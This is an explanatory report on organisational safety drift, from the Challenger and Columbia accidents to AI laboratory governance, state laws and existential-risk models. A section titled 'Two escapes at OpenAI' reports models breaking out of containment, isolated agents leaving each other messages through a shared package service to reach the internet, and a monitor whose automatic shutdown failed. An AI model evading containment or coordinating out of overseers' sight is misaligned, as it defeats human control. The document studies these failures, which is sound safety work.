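In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. The crewman who should have closed the doors was asleep, but Rasmussen's diagram of the accident also includes the ship's transfer to Zeebrugge, the design of the berth there, excess passengers and pressure to save time. People in different places made the decisions behind these conditions, and none of them could see how the decisions combined. Rasmussen thought that if one trigger had been missing in a case like this, another would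 very likely have set off the accident later.

Safety campaigns counter the drift only while they last. Wider safety margins may not last either, because people tend to respond by taking more risks, as when drivers with better brakes drive less carefully. Rasmussen preferred to make the boundary of safe operation visible and let people practise working near it.

His model gives no way to calculate how fast an organisation will drift, and it is easy to fit to any accident afterwards. Drift is also not inevitable. Airlines have competed fiercely on price for decades while flying has become much safer.

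### Challenger and Columbia

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets that rubber O-rings were supposed to seal. Engineers had found a damaged O-ring after the second shuttle flight, in 1981. The design allowed for no damage, but the shuttle had returned safely, so they studied the damage and judged it acceptable. Later they accepted worse damage by the same reasoning.

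The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She found that managers had mostly followed the safety rules, although she had expected to find that they broke them to keep to the schedule.

On the evening before Challenger's launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised against flying in such cold weather. NASA managers challenged their evidence, the company's own managers overruled them, and Challenger took off at about 2°C. The evidence was stronger than anyone at the meeting realised. The presidential commission that investigated the accident found O-ring damage on all four flights launched at 17°C or below, but on only 3 of the 20 launched at 19°C or above. The engineers had missed this pattern because they looked mainly at flights with damage.

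The successful flights were also weaker evidence of safety than NASA thought. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission, found that managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while engineers' estimates were closer to 1 in 100. Even if the engineers were right, the first 24 flights had a 79% chance of all succeeding, as they did.

NASA redesigned the joint and set up a new safety office, and the next 87 missions returned safely. Then in February 2003 Columbia broke up on its way home, killing another seven people. A piece of insulating foam had hit its wing during launch. Foam was never supposed to come off, but it had done so on more than 80% of the flights with usable pictures, and managers had come to see it as a maintenance problem. While Columbia was in orbit, engineers asked for images of the damaged area, and managers turned them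 down.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that NASA's culture had as much to do with the accident as the foam that struck the shuttle's wing. The shuttle programme had lost about 40% of its purchasing power in a decade, and managers were trying to meet a deadline for the International Space Station. The safety office got its money from the programme it was supposed to check. The board recommended a separate technical authority with its own funding and no responsibility for the schedule.

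### How long people remember an accident

The Challenger and Columbia shuttle accidents were 17 years apart. Liu and Triantis review studies of airlines, mines and rocket launches in *A Dynamic Model on Organizational Learning and Forgetting based on “Serious” Errors*. Those studies found that organisations learn more from severe failures than from mild ones. Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai found that knowledge gained from failures in the launch industry faded more slowly than knowledge from successes.

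Liu and Triantis also built a simulation in which a serious error makes a company pay attention to safety, and the attention then wears off until the next error. Simulated companies that emphasised safety had fewer errors, so they had fewer failures to learn from. The simulation contains no new data, so we can't use it to determine how long the cycle lasts.

In 1977 Paul Sibly and Alastair Walker pointed out that major bridge collapses had happened about 30 years apart since the 1840s, perhaps because the engineers who remembered one disaster had retired before the next. A few selected collapses can't establish a rule. But if lessons are lost when the people who remember a disaster leave, they could be lost much faster in an AI laboratory, where people often change jobs after a few years.

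### Normal accidents and high reliability

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents however careful their operators are, because their parts affect one another in ways nobody planned and faults spread before anyone can work out what is happening. People on the spot need to use their own judgement to deal with unplanned interactions, but fast-spreading faults require strict central control, and Perrow thought an organisation couldn't have both. Adding safety devices may not help, because they also make the system more complicated.

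Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and their colleagues at Berkeley studied organisations that seemed to stay careful, such as air traffic control centres and aircraft carriers. On a carrier, officers give the orders in quiet periods, but when aircraft are landing, decisions pass to whoever knows most about the problem. Even a junior sailor can stop a landing. The psychologist Karl Weick described a seaman who reported losing a tool on the deck. The commander sent the airborne aircraft to land ashore while the crew searched, and praised the seaman at a ceremony the next day.

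A 1989 World Bank workshop described organisations such as aircraft carriers as operating efficiently and safely even close to their safety limits, and management in many other industries as having failed to keep up with more complex technology. But carrier crews constantly rehearse the same operations with equipment that changes slowly, whereas AI laboratories replace their most dangerous systems every few months.

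The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories on American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). The nuclear forces had strict discipline, constant training and many backup systems, and they had never caused an accidental nuclear explosion. Yet Sagan found a long series of near misses in their records. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a guard at a base in Minnesota shot at a bear climbing the fence, mistaking it for an intruder, and raised the alarm at other airfields. At one in Wisconsin, a wrongly wired alarm sent pilots to their nuclear-armed fighters, and an officer had to drive onto the runway, flashing his lights, to stop them.

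Some safety measures created new dangers. The air force kept a bomber circling near its early-warning radar at Thule, in Greenland, so that the crew could report whether a lost signal meant a Soviet attack. In 1968 a bomber on this duty crashed a few miles from the base with four hydrogen bombs on board. If it had hit the radar, commanders might have mistaken the accident for a Soviet attack.

Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory explained the record better. His evidence shows that careful organisations can have many more close calls than outsiders know about, but it can't show how much of the good record was luck. Perrow's theory is also hard to refute, because any accident-free period could be luck.

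### Practices with the best evidence

Researchers know more about particular practices than about whole organisations. The best evidence is for independent inspection. David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson (2012) compared Californian workplaces that inspectors had picked at random with similar ones they hadn't picked. In the inspected workplaces, injuries fell by 9.4% and the cost of injuries fell by 26%, with no sign of lost jobs or sales.

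Training also seems to help. American hospitals for military veterans trained surgical teams to hold briefings and speak up about problems, and surgical deaths fell by 18%, compared with 7% in hospitals that hadn't yet had the training. The hospitals weren't randomly assigned, so part of the difference could have another cause.

Incident reporting has a long record but less direct proof that it works. Since 1976 American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes to a system run by NASA, with some protection from punishment. They and other aviation workers have sent in more than two million reports, but nobody can count the accidents these reports prevented. Authority to stop work is even harder to study, though the shuttle accidents show what can happen without it. In both cases engineers had well-founded doubts but no power to act on them.

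### Two escapes at OpenAI

In July 2026, during an internal hacking test, OpenAI's models got past the controls that kept them off the internet and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report, says that OpenAI's research computers shared a service for downloading software packages, and that agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another used this service to leave each other messages and then to reach the internet. This is the kind of unplanned interaction Perrow had in mind.

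OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced on 18 August that the company had stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI had never before paused any development over safety. Its policy committed it to pause once a model reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability, and it thought its new Astra model might have reached that level.

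OpenAI extended its monitoring, which had not covered every training run in which models used tools. The new system uses about 20% as much compute as the work it monitors. When it detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts staff, who have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the work.

The system faced a real escape a month later, on 20 September, when a research model that was supposed to be offline found a gap in the network's filters and sent a question to an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. If the 30-minute rule applied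 to this alert, staff missed the deadline by about two hours.

The question itself did no known harm, but OpenAI suspended training and testing of its most capable models until 1 October. It also decided not to resume training the model that had escaped.

The rules that followed address these failures. *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026) reported the new ban in October. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The output also stops if the system itself breaks down, so a failure like the one in September should now halt the work instead of letting it continue. OpenAI also has its strongest models attack the containment to look for gaps.

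OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, sets out different safeguards for research, staff use and public release. A model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on containment and monitoring because it accepts that it can't yet count on training alone to prevent harm. Staff use is much riskier because the model can then reach the internet, internal messages and the company's source code.

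OpenAI also wants safety documentation before it continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, the documentation would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls this an aspiration, since each new level of ability can bring behaviour that nobody predicted.

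These are serious measures, and OpenAI adopted them quickly. But an organisation is usually most careful just after an accident. A better test will come after two or three years without one, when a manager under pressure to cut costs notices how much compute the monitors use.

### Rules that companies can rewrite

OpenAI has let a large safety commitment lapse in a way its customers would not have noticed. In July 2023 it promised a fifth of the compute it had secured by then to a team working on how to control superhuman AI. It dissolved the team less than a year later, and Fortune reported that the team had never received anything close to that share.

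Companies have also loosened their written rules. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that OpenAI stopped treating mass manipulation as a critical risk in April 2025. The same revision let OpenAI relax its requirements if a rival released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. By contrast, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework five months later. In February 2026, Time reported that Anthropic had dropped its pledge not to train more capable models unless it could guarantee in advance that its safeguards were adequate. Anthropic promised regular public reports on risk instead.

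Anthropic published a 186-page document shortly before OpenAI's August pause. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that Anthropic used the document to argue that it didn't need to pause as long as its safeguards held. Three months later, Anthropic delayed one of its own training runs.

An organisation can loosen a rule without drifting into carelessness. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), most of OpenAI's framework dated from 2023, when many of the dangers it covered were still theoretical, so some of it was bound to need changing. But the shuttle engineers also had reasons each time they accepted more damage. It helps to check whether a company published evidence against the old rule before that rule got in its way. In March 2025, a researcher named Trager told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI hadn't made the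 case that its new standards were better than its earlier ones.

It also matters who can block a risky decision. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders can reject its advice, and a board committee oversees those leaders. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, told Fortune (2025) that the committee could request delays to a release, but he declined to say whether it had ever had to. This arrangement gives the advisers less independence than the Columbia board recommended for NASA, because the leaders who can overrule them are also responsible for the schedule.

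*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources to describe the mood at the two companies in November 2026. Many employees no longer believed that their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted to stop training new models. Researchers also feared that executives would put profit before safety. OpenAI replied that its new requirements could slow releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company might hold back even if doing so hurt its own interests.

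Anonymous complaints can't show how common a view is, and worried people have more reason to talk to a reporter. But the engineers who worried about Challenger and Columbia were right, and managers would have lost little by checking. The AI employees have at least one advantage over those engineers, because their warnings became public before a disaster.

### How many people do this work?

Stephen McAleese estimated in 2025 that about 600 people worldwide worked full time on technical AI safety and another 500 on related work such as policy. The figures are rough, partly because it is hard to decide which laboratory staff to count, and the field has probably grown since. A few hundred people can sustain a speciality if they stay in touch, but they divide into much smaller groups, and only a few dozen may know a particular method well.

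Britain's AISI had a budget of about £66 million a year in 2025, more than any similar body. By early 2026, one of the largest training runs cost more than five times as much. In the United States, Congress allowed up to $10 million for the equivalent institute in 2024. The government renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, dropping the word "safety".

Much of the independent work on AI safety depends on a few wealthy donors. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, so did its charitable Future Fund, which had committed about $160 million to causes including AI safety. Some researchers lost grants they had already planned their work around.

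### What the law requires

Bengio and colleagues noted in February 2026 that most efforts to manage AI's risks were still voluntary. Since 2025, three American states have made some of these efforts compulsory for the largest developers.

| Law | Takes effect | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
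| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 |

Illinois is the first state to require such audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Given the evidence on workplace inspections, they may be the most valuable part of the three laws, if auditors get enough access and don't depend on pleasing the companies that hire them.

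All three laws leave companies to write their own frameworks, and none limits how capable a model may be. In New York, the fine for a first violation can be up to $1 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). That is 0.2% of yearly revenue for a company at the law's $500 million threshold, and a much smaller share for the leading laboratories.

California's reporting rules also leave a gap for near misses. Their definition of a critical incident mostly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so a company could have many smaller escapes without having to report them. In June 2026 one of OpenAI's agents bypassed restrictions on an Australian government website, and TechSpot reports that the authorities learned of it only in September.

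Companies' most dangerous models may also be ones they never release. An unreleased research model was responsible for the September escape, and another played the main part in July's. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with Californian and European rules, covers publicly released models but includes internal models only "in some cases". California requires large developers to send summaries of the risks from internal use to the state, but these provide much less scrutiny than an inspection would.

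### A limit that rivals would share

A laboratory that slows down alone may lose customers to one that doesn't. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) explains that this is OpenAI's argument for common limits. Altman and Brockman want the first safety check under those limits to test how well people can monitor the model.

Laboratories would also need a way to tell when a model had reached a limit. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggests using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests:

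perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. If p is always 1 in 4, perplexity is 4, as if the model were choosing at random among four equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would score 1, so a limit would set a minimum score, and a laboratory would have to prove that its safeguards were good enough before going below it.

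Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He added that it would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at long tasks without making it better at predicting text.

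The last objection is the most serious, because Hubinger fears reinforcement learning on long tasks more than any other kind of training, and a limit on perplexity alone could encourage laboratories to use it. Perplexity might still be useful as a trigger for closer inspection, as long as nobody treats a passing score as proof of safety.

### The work that has to continue

Keeping advanced AI under control depends on several jobs that somebody must do continuously. Most of them belong to the companies that build the models.

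| Job | Who does it now | If they stop |
|---|---|---|
| Training each new model to behave well | Developers | Old models stay as they are, but new ones may misbehave in unfamiliar situations |
| Containing and monitoring models | Developers | Escapes continue until an outsider notices |
| Halting dangerous work | Developers, with systems like Control Room | Staff must find and stop each job by hand |
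| Independent testing | AISI and groups such as METR and Apollo Research | Companies judge their own models |
| Reporting incidents | Developers, who must tell state officials about the worst | Other laboratories repeat the same mistakes |
| Delaying a model | Company leaders and boards | Nobody inside the company can overrule the schedule |
| Enforcing the rules | State officials and the European Commission | Published frameworks become ordinary promises |
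| Training new researchers | Universities, laboratories and charities | Expertise shrinks as people leave |

Independent testing is probably the easiest safeguard to lose. Outside groups need the developer's permission to examine an unreleased model, and they have far less money than the developer does. If AISI closed, METR and others could do some of its work, but they lack a government's access to secret information about weapons and cyberattacks. Companies would keep publishing test results, so the public might not notice much change.

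A failed halt system also goes unnoticed until someone needs it, unless the laboratory tests it. Laboratories could stage a harmless escape every month without warning the staff on duty, and publish how long the staff took to stop it. In September 2026 the published time would have been more than two and a half hours.

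## Whether safety must be kept up forever

Companies and governments have to keep monitoring, testing and halting AI systems for as long as those systems are dangerous. If that is forever, even very good safety work will eventually fail, because a small risk that never goes away adds up. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at about 1 in 6. He defines this as a permanent destruction of humanity's potential, through extinction, a collapse without recovery or an inescapable dystopia. If every century were that dangerous, humanity would have about a 16% chance of avoiding such a catastrophe for ten centuries.

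### How fast risk has to fall

The hazard rate is the chance of a failure in a period, given that none has happened before. If r₁ is the hazard rate in the first century, r₂ the rate in the second, and so on, then

chance of surviving = (1 − r₁) × (1 − r₂) × (1 − r₃) × …

Over an unlimited number of centuries, this product stays above zero only if the risks add up to a finite total.

| Risk per century | Survive 10 centuries | Survive 100 centuries | Survive indefinitely |
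|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1 in 6 | 16% | 1 in 83 million | 0% |
| Always 1% | 90% | 37% | 0% |
| 1 in 6, then 1 in 7, then 1 in 8, and so on | 33% | 5% | 0% |
| 1 in 6, then half as much each century | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 1%, then a tenth less each century | 94% | 90% | 90% |

In the third row, the risk falls every century, but too slowly to prevent an eventual catastrophe. In the fourth row, half of all the risk humanity will ever face comes in the first century.

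Ord calls the goal existential security, a state in which risk "is low and stays low". *What is existential security*, which collects passages from the book, explains why he thinks people could reach it without working harder every century. Better institutions and a better understanding of risk would protect many later centuries as well as the present one. New dangers might also stop appearing if technology reached a ceiling, as it eventually would under Bostrom's completion conjecture. The risk also doesn't have to keep falling forever if it gets low enough. At 1 in 100 trillion a year, the total risk over a trillion years would be about 1%.

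### Failures that people can repair

People can recover from most safety failures. Suppose that a monitoring system works for 50 years on average before it fails, and that people take five years on average to notice and repair the fault. The failure rate f is then 0.02 a year and the repair rate m is 0.2. Over a long period there are as many repairs as failures, so the share of time the system works is

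m / (m + f) = 0.2 / 0.22 = 91%

Repairing faults twice as fast or halving the failure rate would raise the share of time the system works to 95%. If repairs took 40 years, roughly as long as the British navy trusted lime juice to prevent scurvy, the system would work only 56% of the time.

The formula is not reassuring when a failure causes irreversible harm. If each year with a broken monitor carries a 1% chance of such harm, the risk comes to about 9% a century. Repairing faults within a year would cut the risk to about 2%, but a constant 2% a century still leads to catastrophe eventually.

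### A time of perils

Many people who think existential risk is high also expect it to fall. The astronomer Carl Sagan described a "time of perils", in which a civilisation has the power to destroy itself but hasn't yet learned to control that power. If it survives this period, it becomes much safer.

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that people who believe the danger will soon pass rely on this hypothesis more heavily than they have justified. Suppose all centuries are equally valuable and the risk of existential catastrophe stays at 20% per century. The expected future is then worth only four centuries, and cutting this century's risk from 20% to 18% adds a tenth of a century. The same cut would be enormously valuable if the danger were about to pass.

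| Length of the dangerous period | Later risk 1% per century | Later risk 0.1% | Later risk 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 1.6 | 16 | 160 |
| 10 centuries | 0.4 | 2.8 | 27 |
| 50 centuries | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The figures give the gain, in centuries' worth of value, from cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%. The gain is large only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is very low. But if the present is dangerous because of new technology, even more powerful technology could make the future more dangerous.

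Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser. Thorstad replies that they don't explain how wisdom would grow or why it would reduce risk so much. Greater unity, for instance, would give governments a stronger reason to protect everyone. But several countries already have at least 5% of the world's people, so a government of all humanity would have at most 20 times as many people to protect as each of them does.

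Settling other planets would help with asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts the total natural risk at only about 1 in 10,000 over the next century. Settlement would help much less against a hostile AI or an engineered disease, which could probably reach Mars too.

These objections show that nobody should take a lasting fall in risk for granted, but they don't show that risk will stay high. Thorstad also leaves aside the possibility that AI itself could end the dangerous period. As a matter of policy, there is still good reason to prevent catastrophes, since one this century would kill people alive now.

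### Why standing still could be dangerous

The philosopher William MacAskill argues in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that stopping technological progress may not be the safest response to dangerous technology, because humanity could stop at a level of technology that is itself dangerous. He compares this to a climber on a cliff without a rope, who will tire and fall if they stay still. If technology had stopped in the 1920s, for example, people would have had to keep burning fossil fuels, with no solar panels or nuclear power to replace them.

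Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) notes that MacAskill expects stagnation because discoveries are getting harder and richer countries have fewer children. AI weakens this prediction, because copies of a model could make up for a shortage of human researchers. But governments could still cause stagnation deliberately.

Whether stopping helps depends on the source of the danger. State risk comes from having a technology, as when several countries own nuclear weapons. Transition risk comes from developing or releasing something new. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* traces this distinction to Bostrom.

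Suppose a dangerous stage of technology will last ten decades at the present pace and include ten risky discoveries. The table compares the case where each decade carries a 1% risk with the case where each discovery does.

| Policy | Catastrophe if the decades are risky | Catastrophe if the discoveries are risky |
|---|---|---|
| Continue at the present pace | 9.6% | 9.6% |
| Go twice as fast | 4.9% | 9.6% |
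| Stop halfway and stay there for 1,000 years | 65% | 4.9% |

AI probably involves both transition risks, which come from making a change, and state risks, which last as long as a dangerous situation does. Training a much more capable model is a transition, and stopping is the best policy for that kind of risk. Stopping is by far the worst policy for a state risk, such as hostile groups already having copies of a dangerous model, because the risk continues even if nobody trains another.

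### Growth that pays for safety

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) gives a reason to expect the dangerous stage to end. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they become willing to pay more for safety. Risk could therefore rise and then fall, as some kinds of pollution have done in countries that grew rich. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) finds the general idea consistent with the evidence, such as the sharp rise in research spending on alternative energy.

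The model has two main equations:

consumption = A · x

hazard rate = δ · A^α · x^β

A is the level of technology and x is the share of possible consumption that people keep. They give up the rest for safety, for example by banning a risky process or paying for systems to detect pandemics. The constant δ sets the overall level of risk, α measures how much danger new technology adds, and β measures how well sacrifices reduce it. Suppose α is 1 and β is 2. If technology doubles and people use all of the gain for safety, x halves and consumption stays the same. Doubling A multiplies the hazard rate by 2 and halving x multiplies it by one-quarter, so the hazard rate halves.

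The hopeful result depends on three assumptions:

- Sacrifices for safety must be powerful enough to outweigh the danger from new technology, which means that β is larger than α.
- Extra consumption must lose its value quickly enough as people get richer. In the simulation, doubling someone's consumption makes an extra dollar worth only about 35% as much to them. If its value fell too slowly, people would never spend enough on safety, and catastrophe would eventually be certain.
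- Governments must choose the best balance between consumption and safety. They can care much more about the present than the future, but they can't ignore a safety measure that is worth its cost.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner simulated a world where the hazard rate is about 0.1% a year today, rises for roughly another 25 years, and then falls. Humanity's chance of long-term survival in this simulation is about 65%. These figures are illustrative, since the economists chose them partly to make the curve easy to see. The simulation also assumes, unrealistically, that people spend nothing on safety until the risk is about to fall, but small changes to the equations can correct this without altering the long-run result.

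In the simulation, jumping ten years ahead in technology raises the chance of survival by only about 0.7 percentage points. Reducing all future risk by a tenth, with no change in growth, raises it by almost 3 points. So even if the model is right, faster growth is a fairly weak way to improve safety, although it has other benefits.

### When the model fails

Thorstad criticised an earlier version of the model for treating consumption as the cause of existential risk, when most people who worry about that risk are more concerned about technologies such as AI and engineered diseases. The 2024 version lets technology raise the hazard rate directly, which largely resolves this criticism.

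The assumption of good policy is harder to defend. Every country benefits when another pays to prevent a global catastrophe, so each has a reason to pay too little. Rivalry makes this worse. In a forum discussion of the first draft of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a commenter named Carl argues that fear of conquest can drive governments to build dangerous weapons however rich they are. The United States and the Soviet Union built tens of thousands of nuclear warheads while getting richer, so wealth alone doesn't make governments cautious.

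Trammell and Aschenbrenner also give an example in which faster growth makes catastrophe certain, because risky technology speeds up while safety tools keep improving on their original schedule. This example may fit AI better than their main model does, because AI has so far helped laboratories more with improving algorithms than with inventing new ways to test models.

People's thinking is also hard to speed up. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) imagine the past century's events happening ten times as fast. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to choose a response to the Soviet ultimatum. A society could pass through a dangerous stage sooner and still be worse off if its leaders made more mistakes on the way.

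When growth itself creates the risk, the effect of speed depends on whether simultaneous discoveries are more dangerous than separate ones. In the 2024 model without safety policy, the total risk from reaching a given level of technology is proportional to

speed^(ζ − 1)

If ζ is 1, speed makes no difference to the total risk. If ζ is 2, going twice as fast doubles it, which could happen if laboratories have less time to learn from each model before they train the next. If ζ is less than 1, going faster lowers the risk. Good safety policy makes it more likely that faster growth will help, but a complete stop is still the safest choice if all the danger comes from transitions.

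Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) revised the paper to cover a world that already has some dangerous technology. They now conclude that the safest growth rate is "typically positive and may easily be high". Transition risk can limit that rate, according to a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), but the rate stays above zero as long as there is any state risk. This is an argument against permanent stagnation, but it doesn't rule out a slowdown in one especially dangerous field.

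In his original paper, Aschenbrenner also accepted that catastrophe may be unavoidable, even with growth, if larger economies are much more dangerous and research produces rapidly diminishing returns. A commenter in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* suspects that Aschenbrenner's optimistic result came mainly from assuming that safety research reduces risk exponentially and fast. Nobody has measured how fast safety research reduces risk from AI.

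### How long is it worth waiting?

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed delaying superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the plan would slow research, require laboratories to be more open and spread power among more companies and countries.

The risk added by such a delay can be estimated roughly. Suppose that superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2028 and would remove every other existential risk, and that those risks now total 0.1% a year. Waiting 12 more years would then add about 1.2 percentage points of risk. The delay would improve humanity's chance of survival if researchers used it to reduce the chance of an AI catastrophe by more than that, say from 10% to 8%. This calculation is biased towards haste, because superintelligence might not remove the other risks at all.

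Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, is less willing to wait because he considers only the interests of people already alive. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. Everyone alive today will die without a medical breakthrough, so many might rationally accept a high risk for a chance at a much longer life. Under many of the assumptions he tries, the best plan is to develop highly capable AI quickly and then pause briefly before using it fully. He also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

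In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls this kind of argument for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom's conclusion depends heavily on leaving out future generations. Someone who counts them would usually accept a longer wait, because losing a small part of the future to delay is better than losing all of it to extinction.

### Could AI do the upkeep?

People might not have to maintain safety forever if AI could do it for them. *AGI and lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that this would be technically possible with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do almost any mental work a person can. AGI could preserve a detailed set of values exactly and run institutions that pursued those values for at least millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

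Human institutions drift because their members die and their successors interpret the founders' wishes differently. An AI could keep exact copies of itself. If a later system had to settle what a rule meant, it could run an original copy and ask it.

Stored copies also decay, but computers can correct the errors. Suppose a computer keeps three copies of every digit in a file, and each copy has a 1% chance of going wrong before the next check. At each check, the computer restores all three to whatever the majority shows. The chance that the majority is wrong is about 1 in 3,000 with three copies, 1 in 100,000 with five, and 1 in 80 million with nine. An institution could cut this risk about thirtyfold by adding two copies, as long as the copies fail independently. The risk could easily fall fast enough for values to survive indefinitely.

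Lock-in would preserve a mistake just as well, because it reduces both the failure rate and the repair rate almost to zero. If somebody locked in the monitoring system from the earlier example at a random moment, there would be a 9% chance that it would stay broken permanently.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) gives an example of such a mistake. If developers fixed an AI's values before anyone realised that rising consumption was increasing the risk of extinction, the AI might underestimate the danger and never act on it. People could also make a permanent mistake gradually. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) cites Bostrom's warning that humanity's core values could erode over a long time, although early choices might already have made the outcome inevitable.

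### Doubts about lock-in

Crooked Timber objects that such an institution would need the great powers to agree, which it considers utopian while climate change adds to the strain between them. This is a good reason to doubt a peaceful lock-in. But one country or company with a large enough lead in AI might not need anyone's agreement, and its values would be less likely to suit everyone else.

In Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”: lock-in*, a supporter of the idea admits that his own case for societies lasting billions of years is "pretty hand-wavy". The technical argument is much stronger for storing values than for acting on them. An institution would have to deal with new weapons and rivals for millions of years, so it would probably need to upgrade its AI. Each upgrade could change the AI's values, and developers can't yet reliably carry good behaviour from one model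 to the next. Machines would also have to replace chips and power stations, so upkeep would continue even if people no longer did it.

Lock-in might be undesirable even if it worked perfectly. Many past societies accepted slavery, and an institution that preserved their values exactly would have preserved slavery too. People today probably have moral blind spots as well. Ord therefore proposes that humanity reach existential security first and then take time to decide what kind of future it wants, a period he calls the Long Reflection.

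MacAskill and Moorhouse think people can't leave all of these decisions to a future superintelligence, because some will come before a trustworthy one exists. Agreements to share power, for example, may be possible only while nobody knows who will end up with the most. One compromise is to make only a few protections permanent, such as a ban on weapons that could kill everyone. But an institution strong enough to enforce that ban on every government would also be very hard to correct if it misjudged which technologies were dangerous.
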